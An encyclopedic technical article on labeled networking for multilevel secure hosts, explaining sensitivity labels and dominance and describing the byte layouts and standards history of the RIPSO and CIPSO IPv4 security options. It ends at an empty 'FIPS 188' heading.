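# Labeled networking between multilevel hosts: RIPSO, CIPSO and TSIX

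## Sensitivity labels and why they are lost on a network

Labeled networking means sending data with a label that records how sensitive it is. StJohns, Atkinson and Thomas (2009), in *Common Architecture Label IPv6 Security Option (CALIPSO)*, say that most of its users are in government and military networks, and mention banks that restrict information about mergers in the same way. These organisations run operating systems that attach a sensitivity label to every file and running program, and refuse any access the labels do not permit. Data crosses a network in Internet Protocol (IP) packets, whose standard fields have no room for a label, so a file marked SECRET on one machine reaches the next without its label.

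The US Defense Department and computer vendors developed several remedies. RIPSO and CIPSO put the label in each packet's header. TSIX sends further information about the sending program, such as its user and privileges, above the packet layer.

### Levels, categories and dominance

A sensitivity label combines a level with a set of categories. The level is a rank on a single scale, such as UNCLASSIFIED, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET, TOP SECRET. A category (also called a "compartment" in some communities) is a named kind of information for which people need separate permission. StJohns and colleagues give the example of a small company that creates the categories FINANCE and R&D, and gives its accountants access to FINANCE and certain engineers access to R&D. Clearance for a level includes every level below it, but categories are not ranked, so permission for FINANCE gives no access to R&D. A document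 in both categories requires both permissions.

Systems compare labels by a relation that the field calls dominance. Label A dominates label B if A's level is at least B's and A's categories include all of B's. With L for the level and C for the set of categories:

A dominates B if L(A) ≥ L(B) and C(A) ⊇ C(B).

TOP SECRET FINANCE dominates SECRET FINANCE, which dominates plain SECRET. But SECRET R&D and SECRET FINANCE are incomparable, meaning that neither dominates the other, because neither set of categories contains the other. A person cleared for one therefore cannot read data labeled with the other.

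A higher level does not make up for a missing category. In its manual for Trusted Extensions, the labeled version of the Solaris operating system, Oracle compares NEED_TO_KNOW Eng Mkt with INTERNAL Eng Mkt Fin. NEED_TO_KNOW is the higher level, but its label lacks Fin, so the two labels are incomparable. A label therefore cannot be reduced to a single number where higher means more secret. The information sent between two machines has to preserve the categories as well as the level.

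Administrators use a label range to specify which labels a machine may handle. The range has a minimum and a maximum, and the maximum must dominate the minimum. A label is in the range if it dominates the minimum and the maximum dominates it. For example, the range SECRET to TOP SECRET, with no categories in either, includes both of those labels but excludes SECRET FINANCE, because TOP SECRET without FINANCE does not dominate it.

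### No reading up, no writing down

In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation expressed the rules for handling classified information mathematically. The US Defense Department included their two rules in its 1985 criteria for evaluating trusted computers. The Federation of American Scientists has a copy of the criteria in its online archive, *The Rainbow Books*.

- No reading up: a process (a running program) may read a file only if the process's label dominates the file's.
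- No writing down: a process may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the process's.

The writing rule protects against programs that misbehave. Without this rule, a Trojan horse, which is a useful program with a hidden function, could run with a cleared user's full authority and copy a SECRET file into an UNCLASSIFIED one that anybody could read. The program would not break the reading rule, because it would never read anything above its own label.

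Both rules are a form of mandatory access control, meaning the system enforces them and the owner of the data cannot waive them. Ordinary file permissions are discretionary, so the owner can open a file to anyone. Lowering a label normally takes a person with a special privilege, who first checks that the content fits the lower label.

Together, the two rules allow traffic in both directions only when both sides have the same label. A process may both read and write a file only if their labels dominate each other, which requires the labels to be identical. Network traffic usually runs in both directions, since even a simple download sends acknowledgments back to the server. In Oracle's description of Trusted Extensions, the sender and receiver of a packet typically operate at the same label.

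How much of this a computer can enforce depends on the kind of host. A multilevel host is a computer that its owners trust to hold data under several labels at once and to keep them apart. That trust is supposed to rest on evidence from an evaluation under the 1985 criteria, in which a team studies the system's design and source code and looks for ways around the separation. A single-level host does not separate data by label, so its owners have to treat all its data as if it carried the label of the most sensitive item on it. If a server full of press releases also holds one TOP SECRET spreadsheet, they have to treat everything on the server as TOP SECRET. The usual name for this arrangement is "system high".

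### What arrives at the other end

Suppose a payroll program running at SECRET FINANCE on one multilevel host sends a record to a program on another. The sending kernel (the core of the operating system) has the program's label, because it checks that label at every file access. It splits the record into packets, each containing the addresses of the two machines, the port numbers that identify the two programs, and part of the record.

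The addresses, ports and bytes that the receiving kernel has do not determine whether the waiting program may have the data, a decision step that *Security Label Framework for the Internet* (Housley, 1993) calls trusted demultiplexing. Nor do they determine what label the kernel must put on any file in which the program saves the record.

If the kernel guesses too low a label, a program without clearance can read the payroll. If it guesses too high, no process may write the record back to a lower label, so a person has to review and relabel it by hand. On a busy network, guessing high to be safe would gradually push all data towards the highest label.

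At first, and for some years, SELinux, a security system that enforces labels inside the Linux kernel, worked only locally. *Netlabel* (Edge, 2006) described such mechanisms as not involving communication with other machines. SELinux had a call that let a program get the label of the program at the other end of a connection. But Smalley (2005), an SELinux developer at the US National Security Agency, explained on the project's mailing list that the call worked only for a kind of socket that joins two programs on the same machine, so it could not return a label for a remote program.

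### Telling the label or inferring it

The receiving kernel can get a label from bits the sender put in the packet (explicit labeling) or from the circumstances of the packet's arrival (implicit labeling). The simplest implicit scheme assigns one label to each wire. For example, if only SECRET machines are on a cable, the kernel labels everything that arrives through that physical port SECRET.

Taking a packet's label from the wire it arrives on uses no space in the packet and requires nothing of the sender, so it works for single-level hosts that could not write a label anyway. A hostile program cannot change the label by changing the packet, since the label depends on the cabling, which guards can watch. The 1985 criteria allow a single-level channel to carry no labels, provided that an authorized user has a reliable way to tell the system which level the channel is for.

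Every label that an organisation uses needs its own port and cable, so the number of wires becomes a problem. Four levels and three categories make 4 × 2³ = 32 possible labels, and each further category doubles that number, although no organisation uses all the combinations.

Some clues to a packet's label are cheaper to provide than a separate wire. Housley mentions the source address of an Ethernet frame, a well-known port number and the choice of cryptographic key. Moore (2007), in *Question on networking accesses*, recalls that other trusted operating systems could give unlabeled packets a "label of convenience", for example based on the interface they arrived on. Trusted Extensions takes the label from the packet where it can, and otherwise applies a default label that the administrator has set for the sending host. Labels inferred from such clues are assumptions about the sender, and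 they are only as reliable as the clue. A source address, for example, is easy to fake unless something else on the network prevents it. Inferring labels this way also gives everything that shares a clue the same label, which wastes a multilevel host's main ability, handling data at several levels.

With explicit labels, one wire can carry traffic under every label the two hosts support. The 1985 criteria require the protocol on a multilevel channel to pair each label unambiguously with its data. Explicit labels also let routers refuse or redirect individual packets. StJohns and colleagues point out that some distributed file systems mix transactions at different levels within one session, between the same two addresses and ports. SECRET and UNCLASSIFIED requests then share the same wire, addresses and connection, so at the network level only a label on each packet can distinguish them.

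Labeled networking requires an additional protocol, which Packt's *Understanding labeled networking* describes as the major drawback of the approach. Every host has to implement the protocol the same way, every router that makes decisions by label has to spend time parsing it, and an attacker can write a label because it is made of bits.

Real networks mix implicit and explicit labels. In a common layout that StJohns and colleagues describe, all the single-level hosts on a subnetwork share one implicit default label. A gateway at the edge of the subnetwork writes that label into outgoing packets. It also checks the label on each incoming packet, drops the packet if the subnetwork may not receive it, and otherwise removes the label.

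### Forty bytes in the header

Explicit labels in IP version 4, the version for which RIPSO and CIPSO were made, have to fit into a small space. The RFC Editor's *Internet Protocol* (1981) specifies that every packet in this version starts with a header of at least 20 bytes, which holds the packet's length, some housekeeping fields, the source address and the destination address. A sender may also include IP options, which go between the destination address and the data.

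A four-bit field gives the header's length in units of four bytes. Its maximum value is 15, so the header cannot exceed 60 bytes. Twenty of those bytes are compulsory, which leaves at most 40 for all options combined.

Apart from two single-byte fillers, each option consists of a type byte, a length byte and its data. One bit of the type byte controls whether routers copy the option into every fragment when they split a large packet. This bit must be set for a label, or the later fragments would be unlabeled. RIPSO descends from an 11-byte security option in the 1981 specification. Other options, such as the one that records a packet's route, share the same 40 bytes.

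A level fits in one byte, but categories need more space. The obvious encoding gives each category one bit, which is set if the data belongs to that category, so 256 categories take 32 bytes and 1,024 take 128. Ross, Welke and colleagues (1995) surveyed trusted products for the Institute for Defense Analyses in *Recommendations and a Plan of Action for Standardized Security Labeling*. Several of the operating systems in their table had 1,024 categories, and IBM's mainframe system MVS/ESA had 11,761. Bitmaps that large do not fit in an IPv4 header. Housley advised putting large labels in a higher protocol layer, which routers do not read, and leaving in the IP header only what routers need for their decisions.

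Many networks also drop packets that contain IP options, a practice that *Recommendations on Filtering of IPv4 Packets Containing IPv4 Options* (Gont, Atkinson and Pignataro, 2014) describes as widespread. A labeled packet sent over the public Internet might well never arrive. What limits the problem is that organisations label packets on private networks, which they normally keep disconnected from the Internet.

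### What the hosts have to do

For the payroll record to arrive as SECRET FINANCE, the two hosts must agree on what their labels mean. Ross and colleagues give the example of one host that stores TOP SECRET as the number 5 and another that stores it as 61. Neither host can correctly interpret the other's numbers until both belong to a common domain of interpretation, a group of systems that agree on what the numbers in a label mean. The sending kernel then translates its own form of the label into the agreed form and encodes it in the packet. Routers along the way may check the label against the ranges of their interfaces. The receiving kernel also checks the label and translates it into its own local form before handing over any data.

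For some decisions, a host such as a file server may also need the user's identity and the program's privileges, so the sending host has to transmit these along with the label. The hosts or the network around them must also protect the label and these attributes against forgery and alteration. CIPSO does not do this by itself. Edge pointed out that nothing in its specification stops an unauthorized machine from sending packets with arbitrary labels.

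## The Defense Department's packet label: RIPSO

Two hosts can use each other's labels only if they agree on what the labels mean. The US Defense Department defined the meanings for every machine on its shared networks in the Revised IP Security Option, or RIPSO. RIPSO consists of two IP options. The Basic Security Option holds a packet's classification level and a set of flags for the authorities whose rules protect it. The Extended Security Option holds any other label information an authority needs, such as categories.

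### Three versions in ten years

RFC 791, the 1981 specification of the Internet Protocol, already had a security option. (RFCs, or Requests for Comments, are the numbered documents that specify most Internet protocols.) The option was always 11 bytes long. After the type and length bytes came two bytes for the level, two for compartments, two for handling restrictions and three for a code that marked the traffic of a closed group of users. There were sixteen level codes, of which eight had names, including Restricted and the usual four, and eight were spare. RFC 791 lists only the level codes, so implementers had to get the values for the other fields from the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Communications Agency.

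In January 1988, *Draft Revised IP Security Option* (RFC 1038; St. Johns, 1988) replaced this fixed layout with the two-option design. Its text was due to become a change to MIL-STD 1777, the military's IP standard. StJohns and colleagues (the same St. Johns, two decades later) write that the 1988 option's one specific purpose was to help bring a device called BLACKER into service.

Multilevel hosts were to be added to the Defense Data Network, the department's packet network, once it had BLACKER devices, which encrypted IP packets and would let trusted hosts communicate across security levels. Such a device has to decide which hosts may exchange which packets. Because a multilevel host sends packets at several levels from one address, each packet has to carry its own level. The 1988 draft includes a procedure for intermediary devices to check whether two hosts may communicate, using the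 option's values and information they hold about the hosts, though it does not name BLACKER.

The current version is RFC 1108, *U.S. Department of Defense Security Options for the Internet Protocol* (Kent, 1991). Kent kept the 1988 layout but changed every level code and gave two of the flags new meanings. All three versions use type number 130, so a receiver cannot tell from the type which version the sender followed.

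Kent's specification was announced in 1991 as a Proposed Standard, the entry stage of the Internet's standards track. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, which manages that track, later removed the options from it, and Kent's document is now listed as Historic. Military networks kept using the options. In 2014, Gont and colleagues believed that the options were more widely deployed than when they were removed, because multilevel systems had become much more common and nearly all of them supported RIPSO. IANA's *Internet Protocol Version 4 (IPv4) Parameters*, the official register of option numbers, still assigns types 130 and 133 to Kent's two options.

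### The Basic option's level codes

The Basic option has four fields: type, length, classification level and protection authority flags. The type is 130, or 10000010 in binary. The leading 1 means the option is copied into every fragment of the packet, the next two bits give the option's class, and the last five give its number, 2. The length field counts the bytes in the whole option, including the type and length bytes. The minimum length is 3 because the flags field can be omitted.

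The level takes one byte. Each version of the option has its own codes, here in hexadecimal, where two digits stand for one byte:

| Level | 1981 | 1988 | 1991 | 1991 in binary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top Secret | 6BC5 | DE | 3D | 00111101 |
| Secret | D788 | AD | 5A | 01011010 |
| Confidential | F135 | 7A | 96 | 10010110 |
| Unclassified | 0000 | 55 | AB | 10101011 |

None of the 1988 codes is a valid level in the 1991 version, so a receiver built to Kent's specification rejects every labeled packet from a sender built to the 1988 draft. Kent chose the 1991 values for compatibility with security devices already in service, so the draft had probably already diverged from that equipment.

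The obvious encoding would number the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3. Secret would then be 10 in binary and Top Secret 11, and one flipped bit would turn a Top Secret packet into a Secret one. Kent's codes are much further apart. Any two of them differ in at least four of their eight bits (in coding theory, they have a minimum Hamming distance of four). Secret and Confidential, for instance, differ in exactly four:

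Secret: 01011010
Confidential: 10010110

An accident would have to flip exactly those four bits to turn one code into the other. Flipping one, two or three bits of any valid code produces an invalid code, so the receiver can detect the error. In the 1988 codes, the closest pair, Top Secret and Confidential, differ in only three bits. Spacing like this helps only against accidents, since an attacker can write a different valid code.

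The spacing makes it unsafe to compare the codes as numbers. In decimal, Top Secret is 61, Secret is 90, Confidential is 150 and Unclassified is 171, so a program that compares the bytes ranks Unclassified highest. Reversing the comparison puts the four levels in the right order, but this still isn't safe. Suppose a machine may receive Secret and Confidential packets, and its programmer tests whether the level byte lies between 90 and 150. None of the 59 numbers between those two is the code of a named level. A Secret packet whose last bit has flipped has a level byte of 91 and passes the test, so the program misses an error that the codes were supposed to help it detect.

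Kent's table also reserves four codes for future levels, and these are out of numerical order. Two of them, decimal 102 and 204, rank between Confidential and Unclassified. A reversed numerical comparison would put 102 above Confidential and 204 below Unclassified.

For these reasons Kent allows a plain comparison only to test whether two levels are equal, and forbids range checks that rely on arithmetic alone. Implementers can choose how to do ordered comparisons. One simple way is to look the byte up in a table that gives each valid code a rank, reject the packet if the byte isn't in the table, and compare the ranks.

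### The authority flags

After the level come the protection authority flags. Each flag names a US program or agency whose rules apply to the packet's contents. Kent counts bits from the left, starting at 0, and assigns five of them:

- Bit 0: GENSER, general service, which covers ordinary military traffic.
- Bit 1: SIOP-ESI, extremely sensitive information about the US nuclear war plan, under the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
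- Bit 2: SCI, sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence material under the Director of Central Intelligence.
- Bit 3: NSA, the National Security Agency.
- Bit 4: DOE, the Department of Energy.

Bits 5 and 6 are unassigned, and a packet that sets either of them is in error. Bit 7 is 1 if another byte of flags follows and 0 if this is the last, so the field can grow by seven flags at a time. One byte is enough for the five authorities, but Kent requires new implementations to handle at least two bytes, which hold fourteen flags. Anyone who wanted a new flag had to apply to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), preferably before designing the system that would use it.

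In the 1988 draft, the flags partly described the host. A host that ran at a single level set a flag for every authority that had accredited it (approved it for classified work). Kent states that the flags describe the data and do not stand for accrediting authorities, so an NSA flag means that NSA rules protect the packet, regardless of who accredited the host that sent it.

The flags differ from categories because Kent defines no order between one combination of flags and another. Dominance therefore has no meaning for them, and he says that the Bell-LaPadula rules do not apply. Instead, an administrator lists the exact combinations that a machine may send or receive, and the software must have room for at least 256 combinations in each list. For example, a machine could have permission to handle data under SCI and NSA rules together but not under NSA rules alone.

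### A label in four bytes

Take a Secret packet whose contents fall under both SCI and NSA rules. Its Basic option is 82 04 5A 30 in hexadecimal:

- 82 is the type. It is 130 in decimal and 10000010 in binary.
- 04 is the length, four bytes in all.
- 5A is the level, Secret.
- 30 is the flag byte, 00110000 in binary. Bits 2 and 3 are on, for SCI and NSA, and the final 0 means that no more flag bytes follow.

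The header's length must be a multiple of four bytes, so this option needs no padding and makes a standard 20-byte header 24 bytes long. The 1981 option was always 11 bytes long and had to be padded to 12.

If the contents fell under NSA, DOE and SIOP-ESI rules instead, the last byte would be 58, or 01011000. For an Unclassified packet with no flags, the option is just 82 03 AB. An administrator can choose to treat packets without the option the same way as packets with this label.

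A host built to the 1988 draft would misread the first of these labels. It would not recognise 5A as a level, and it would interpret 30 as DSCCS-SPINTCOM and DSCCS-CRITICOM, two programs for which St. Johns lists the Defense Intelligence Agency and the NSA as the sources of further coding rules.

### The Extended option

The Basic option has no field for compartments, although the 1981 option had one. This leaves a large gap even for US intelligence, because the SCI flag shows that a packet contains compartmented information but not which compartment. The IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force) draft for CIPSO, the vendors' alternative to RIPSO, notes that categories and compartments need a second option.

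That second option is the Extended Security Option, type 133 (85 in hexadecimal). The type is followed by a length byte, a one-byte format code, and the additional label information. The format code determines how to read that information. One format might be a bitmap with a bit for each category, and another might be a list of category numbers. Kent defines the procedure for getting a format but does not define any formats himself.

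Getting a format code was a slow and public process. An agency had to submit its plans to DISA, which passed them to the Internet Activities Board, then the overseer of the Internet's technical standards, for a design review. If the plans were classified, the board could set up a committee of people with clearances. After approval, IANA would assign the code, and an RFC would appear at the same time with the exact syntax and an algorithm for accepting or rejecting packets. The RFC had to be detailed enough for different vendors to build products that worked together. It could omit the human-readable names of the categories if publishing them would have restricted who could read the document.

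In St. Johns's 1988 draft, by contrast, the byte in this position was an authority code assigned by the Defense Communications Agency. Whoever received a code could define the rest of the option as they liked and did not have to publish the definition. That suited an agency with secret compartments, but a vendor without access to the definition could not write software for it. Kent's procedure removed that obstacle but required a long review. IANA's register of IPv4 parameters has no list of format codes.

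A packet that has an Extended option but no Basic option is in error. A packet can have a Basic option without an Extended one, and a system that supports the Basic option need not support all, or any, of the Extended formats. A packet can have at most one Basic option, but it can have several Extended options if they fit.

A system's categories often wouldn't fit in the Extended option. Kent's layout leaves five bits for the option's length, so the option cannot be longer than 31 bytes. The type, length and format code take up three of those, leaving 28 bytes, or 224 bits. A bitmap could therefore cover 224 categories, but several trusted operating systems of the 1990s supported 1,024. Adding a second Extended option gains very little, because all the options in a header share 40 bytes.

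Kent also excludes from the Extended option any information that is not part of a label or that only the two end hosts can use. The sending host therefore has to transmit a program's user identity and privileges some other way.

### Banks, companies and other governments

Kent defined both options for the Defense Department's shared data networks. StJohns and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind RFC 1038 and RFC 1108 centred on the department and BLACKER. These assumptions soon cause problems for an organisation outside the US government.

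A bank advising on two mergers has to keep the two teams apart. Their files are equally sensitive, so the bank would give them the same level and give each merger its own category. The Basic option does not carry categories. If the bank uses the Confidential code for both teams, every packet from either team has the label 82 03 96, and a receiving host cannot tell the two teams' packets apart. The company with FINANCE and R&D categories has the same problem, because its SECRET FINANCE payroll record and its SECRET R&D designs both get the label 82 03 5A.

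The Extended option could hold these categories, but only with a registered format code. The bank would have to send its labeling plans to a Defense Department agency, wait for the review, and see its format published in an RFC.

A company could give the existing codes private meanings, for example by using the DOE flag for FINANCE. This would work, with limitations, on a closed network where the company configures every machine. It would have only five flags to use as categories, and it would have to list every permitted combination by hand because standard RIPSO software does not compare flags by dominance. This scheme would fail as soon as the company connected to a defence network, where the same flag means the Department of Energy.

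Other governments' classification levels don't match the American four. StJohns and colleagues list five British levels: UNCLASSIFIED, RESTRICTED, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and MOST SECRET. The 1981 option had a code for RESTRICTED, but Kent's table doesn't. The table has two reserved codes between Unclassified and Confidential, but receivers must treat reserved codes as invalid until a later specification assigns them. A British host would have to send RESTRICTED data either as Unclassified, which exposes it, or as Confidential, which keeps it from people who should be able to read it.

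The same level name can mean different things to different organisations. A British SECRET packet and an American one would both have the level byte 5A, although the two governments clear different people under different rules. StJohns and colleagues point out that SECRET means nothing unless the reader knows which organisation's SECRET it is. The Basic option has no field for that information. A network that belongs to one department doesn't need such a field, but two organisations that share a network have no way to show whose label a packet has.

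## The vendors' packet label: CIPSO

Each Commercial IP Security Option (CIPSO) label includes a number that identifies the group of systems whose levels and categories it uses. RIPSO's Basic option has no such field. With CIPSO, a bank and a foreign ministry can use the same packet format but number their levels and categories differently. CIPSO came from the Trusted Systems Interoperability Group (TSIG), a forum where vendors worked on getting their multilevel products to exchange labeled data.

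### Why vendors wanted a second option

By the early 1990s, vendors were building multilevel operating systems for civil agencies and companies as well as the military. The IETF's *Commercial IP Security Option (CIPSO 2.2)* (1992) says RIPSO did not suit these customers because the Defense Department had designed it only for its own use and because the Extended option had too few format codes for all the possible applications. A format code is one byte, so there can be at most 256.

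John Linn of Digital Equipment Corporation had made a similar case in May 1990 at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the proceedings, *Security Labels for Open Systems* (1990), he said that RIPSO was oriented towards classified data and did not meet commercial users' needs. He also wanted labeling authorities, so that organisations with different policies could define their own labels.

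Even inside the US government, RIPSO's Extended option was splitting into incompatible versions. The Department of Energy's laboratories had written a format with two bytes of categories and up to 14 bytes of handling instructions. The MITRE Corporation was designing another for the Defense Intelligence Agency. C. Douglas Brown of Sandia National Laboratories told the workshop that the two formats were similar but not identical. MITRE's had a "source" byte, which qualified the meaning of the compartment bits after it. Brown thought the formats could become compatible if the Department of Energy swapped two bytes in its format and the Defense Intelligence Agency assigned the department a source value.

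A vendor that sold one product to both agencies would have had to write code for both formats, and more code for each commercial customer with its own format. CIPSO extends the idea of the source byte to the whole label. It has one format for everyone, with a four-byte field for the source.

### The domain of interpretation

To save space, a CIPSO label contains numbers instead of names like SECRET or FINANCE. Each host needs a table to translate the numbers, and unrelated groups may have different tables. In the IETF draft's example, one group uses the number 5 for Unclassified and another uses 1 for the same level. If a packet from the first group contained only the number 5, a host in the second group could treat Unclassified data as more sensitive. A host in the first group could expose secrets by reading the second group's 5 as Unclassified, because 5 might be the second group's highest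 level.

Systems that share a table form a domain of interpretation (DOI). Every CIPSO label includes a number, also called the DOI, that identifies the table the receiving host should use.

The DOI is an unsigned 32-bit number. The working group reserved zero, which leaves 4,294,967,295 possible domains. An organisation that wanted one was to apply to IANA, then write its own table and distribute it to the hosts in its domain. The organisation did not have to show the table to anyone else, since category names can themselves be sensitive.

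This solves the problem of the bank that advises on two mergers. The bank gets a DOI, makes one merger category 0 and the other category 1, and gives both the same level. The two teams' packets have different labels, so a host can keep them apart. The British government could likewise set up a domain with a level for RESTRICTED between its UNCLASSIFIED and CONFIDENTIAL.

Labels from different domains can't be compared directly. StJohns, who had written the 1988 version of RIPSO, set out rules for this case in *Son of IPSO* (StJohns, 1992), a rival proposal to CIPSO. Under these rules, two labels with different DOIs are disjoint, so neither dominates the other, even if all their other fields match. Data may move between two domains only if the owners of both agree and publish a table of equivalent labels. The agreement may cover only some labels, or only one direction. CIPSO's working group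 required gateways between networks to be able to translate a label from one DOI to another, but did not specify how the owners should agree on the translation.

The DOI number only identifies a table. If an administrator enters the table differently on two products, the products will misread each other's labels even though their DOI numbers match.

### The layout

A CIPSO option has four parts:

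| Field | Bytes | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type | 1 | 134, or 86 in hexadecimal |
| Length | 1 | Length of the whole option, at most 40 |
| DOI | 4 | Domain of interpretation, from 1 up |
| Tags | the rest | The label itself |

The type is 10000110 in binary. As in RIPSO, the leading 1 tells routers to copy the option into every fragment of the packet.

A tag is a block of security information in a particular format, starting with a byte for its type and a byte for its length. Having several tag types lets the sender choose a compact way to write each label. The working group defined types 1, 2 and 5, reserved type 0, and set aside types 3 and 4 for work in progress.

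All three defined tags continue with a byte that is always zero, a byte for the level, and then the categories. The zero byte is there so that the categories start an even number of bytes into the option, which many processors handle faster. This works only if the option itself starts on an even boundary, which the draft does not guarantee when another option comes before it.

The level is a number from 0 to 255, and a higher number means a more sensitive level. Software can therefore compare two CIPSO levels in the same domain as ordinary numbers, which is unsafe with RIPSO's codes. However, CIPSO levels lack the wide spacing of RIPSO's codes. Levels 4 and 5 differ in a single bit, so one flipped bit can turn a valid level into another valid level. The IP header's checksum covers its options and detects such an error on the wire, but not one that happens in a host's memory before the host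 computes the checksum.

A packet can have only one CIPSO option, and the option can have only one tag of type 1, 2 or 5, so all the categories have to fit in that tag. IPv4 allows 40 bytes for options. The CIPSO type, length and DOI take six of those bytes and the start of the tag takes four, which leaves 30 for categories. If the packet also has a four-byte RIPSO option, only 26 are left.

CIPSO's more general format makes short labels longer. A label with a level and no categories takes 10 bytes in CIPSO and 3 in RIPSO, or 12 and 4 after padding to a multiple of four.

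### Three ways to write the categories

Tag type 1 is a bitmap with one bit per category, set to 1 if the category is part of the label. The bits run from left to right, starting with category 0 at the leftmost bit of the first byte. The bitmap can be up to 30 bytes long, so it can hold any combination of categories 0 to 239. The sender should leave off any zero bytes at the end, so the bitmap's size depends on the highest category in the label. This tag suits an organisation with fewer than 240 categories, or a larger one that gives low numbers to the categories it uses most.

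In tag type 2, the sender lists the category numbers in ascending order, using two bytes for each. The numbers can go up to 65,534, and 15 of them fit in 30 bytes. This suits a label with a few categories from a very large set. Listing category 5,000 takes two bytes, whereas a bitmap that reached it would need 626.

Tag type 5 lists categories as ranges. Each range takes four bytes, two for its highest category and two for its lowest, and the label includes every category in the range. The ranges must not overlap, and the sender writes them from highest to lowest. The sender can omit the last two bytes if the lowest range goes down to category 0. A tag can have at most seven ranges.

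Ranges suit labels that include nearly every category. Suppose a system has 1,024 categories and an administrator's process runs with all of them. A bitmap would take 128 bytes and a list 2,048. A range from 1,023 down to 0 takes only two bytes, 03 FF, because the 0 can be omitted. Seven ranges are enough to represent the full set with six separate categories left out.

| Tag type | Category numbers | Most it can hold | Bytes for the categories |
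| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, bitmap | 0 to 239 | all 240 | one for every eight numbers, up to the highest in the label |
| 2, list | 0 to 65,534 | 15 categories | two per category |
| 5, ranges | 0 to 65,534 | 7 ranges | four per range |

### One label in two encodings

Suppose the small company with FINANCE and R&D categories has DOI 5. In its table, level 5 is SECRET, category 3 is FINANCE and category 17 is R&D. It wants to send a document labeled SECRET with both categories. Here is the option with a bitmap and with a list, in hexadecimal:

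| Field | Tag type 1 | Tag type 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option type | 86 | 86 |
| Option length | 0D (13 bytes) | 0E (14 bytes) |
| DOI | 00 00 00 05 | 00 00 00 05 |
| Tag type | 01 | 02 |
| Tag length | 07 | 08 |
| Zero byte | 00 | 00 |
| Level | 05 | 05 |
| Categories | 10 00 40 | 00 03 00 11 |

The full bitmap version is 86 0D 00 00 00 05 01 07 00 05 10 00 40. The bitmap itself is easier to follow in binary:

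- 10 is 00010000, which covers categories 0 to 7. The fourth bit from the left is on, for category 3.
- 00 covers categories 8 to 15, none of which is in the label.
- 40 is 01000000, which covers categories 16 to 23. The second bit from the left is on, for category 17.

The full list version is 86 0E 00 00 00 05 02 08 00 05 00 03 00 11. It ends with the two category numbers, 3 and 17 (11 in hexadecimal). Both versions need padding to 16 bytes, so the bitmap's one-byte advantage disappears. With tag type 5, each category would need its own range, and the option would be 18 bytes long.

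Two equal labels can have different bytes, so a receiving host has to decode a label before comparing it with anything.

### Labels that do not fit

Some labels are too big for every tag, because a tag has only 30 bytes available for categories. For example, a label might have 20 categories, numbered 300, 310, 320 and so on up to 490. A bitmap would have to reach category 490, which takes 62 bytes. A list would take 40 bytes. Tag type 5 would take 80 bytes, because no two of the categories are next to each other and it would need 20 separate ranges.

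More generally, a label cannot be sent if it has all of these properties:

- It has more than 15 categories.
- At least one of them is numbered above 239.
- They form more than seven separate runs of consecutive numbers.

The sender cannot split the categories between two tags or two options, because the draft allows only one of each. It also cannot leave some out, because the receiving host would then give the data to people without permission for the missing ones. Adding categories would be safer. The single range from 300 to 490 fits easily, but it includes 171 categories besides the original 20, and the receiving host would require permission for all 191. Under the draft, the sender has to discard a packet whose label does not fit.

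An organisation can make this less likely by numbering related categories consecutively in its table, so that a label with many of them becomes a few ranges, and by giving numbers below 240 to categories that often appear together in unrelated combinations. It can't cover every combination this way on a system with 1,024 categories.

### Fixed-length labels, private tags and the required minimum

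Routers handle fields of a fixed length most efficiently, so the working group defined a fixed-length form of tag type 1. The bitmap in this form is always 10 bytes long, with zeros at the end if necessary, and covers categories 0 to 79. The whole option is then 20 bytes long, a multiple of four, and needs no padding if it is the only option. The company's document would have this label:

86 14 00 00 00 05 01 0E 00 05 10 00 40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00

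The extra zeros make the packet four bytes longer than the ordinary form after padding, but they let a router find every field in the same place in every packet.

Routers probably never made much use of this form. In 2014, Gont and colleagues knew of no IP router that implemented CIPSO. They considered it impractical to filter packets by the option's contents because its syntax and length vary.

Tag types above 127 are private. The authority for a domain can define them freely, for example to support a security policy that levels and categories cannot express. Two domains can use the same private tag number for different formats, so software needs both the DOI and the tag number to read a private tag. The working group restricted private tags to closed networks. It also required any product that supports them to support at least one domain that uses only tag types 1 to 127, which prevents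 a vendor from selling a product that supports only its own tags.

Every CIPSO implementation must be able to send the ordinary form of tag type 1 and must accept any valid tag type 1, including the fixed-length form. It must support at least one DOI and should support several. Tag types 2 and 5 are optional, and a host rejects a packet with a tag type it does not recognise unless its administrator has configured it to ignore that type.

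Two products can therefore both comply with the draft and still fail to exchange the company's document. If the sender encodes the label as a list and the receiver supports only bitmaps, the receiver will discard the packet, even though a bitmap could have held the same label. An organisation can rely only on tag type 1 and categories 0 to 239 to work between arbitrary products.

### A draft that never became a standard

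Much of CIPSO's text came from Gary Winiger of Sun Microsystems, who had published an earlier version for a workshop at the INTEROP 89 conference. The IETF set up a working group for it on 12 March 1991, according to the IETF's *Concluded WG Commercial Internet Protocol Security Option (cipso)*. The group's first Internet Draft, the IETF's *Commercial IP Security Option* (1991), presented the option as a complement to RIPSO, not a replacement. Its layout and three tags were already the same as in version 2.2.

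In 1992 StJohns circulated *Son of IPSO*, which he intended as a single option for everyone, replacing both RIPSO and CIPSO. It also had a DOI, with a fifth byte that let each owner divide a domain into 256 parts, for instance to change the meaning of its numbers every year. To stay compatible with RIPSO's codes, StJohns did not require the level numbers to be in order. He also defined an optional checksum tag covering the source address and the label.

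The working group discussed his proposal at length in July 1992. The group's chair, Ron Sharp of AT&T, reported that it also spent much of that meeting on its relationship with TSIG and on how to get more IETF members to take part (Sharp 1992, *Minutes of the Commercial Internet Protocol Security Option Working Group (CIPSO)*). Version 2.2 of CIPSO is dated 16 July 1992.

An Internet Draft is a working document that lasts at most six months, and version 2.2 expired on 15 January 1993. The group tried again that March with a new draft under a slightly different name, *Common IP Security Option* (Sharp, 1993), but it also expired. By then the group had been trying to reach Proposed Standard for more than a year, according to *Minutes of the Commercial Internet Protocol Security Option Working Group (CIPSO)* (Sharp, 1993). The IETF closed the group on 7 March 1995 without publishing CIPSO as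 an RFC.

Later work nevertheless refers to version 2.2. Gont and colleagues cite it as the specification, and the Linux kernel, which supports CIPSO, has a copy of the IETF draft in its documentation.

### FIPS 188

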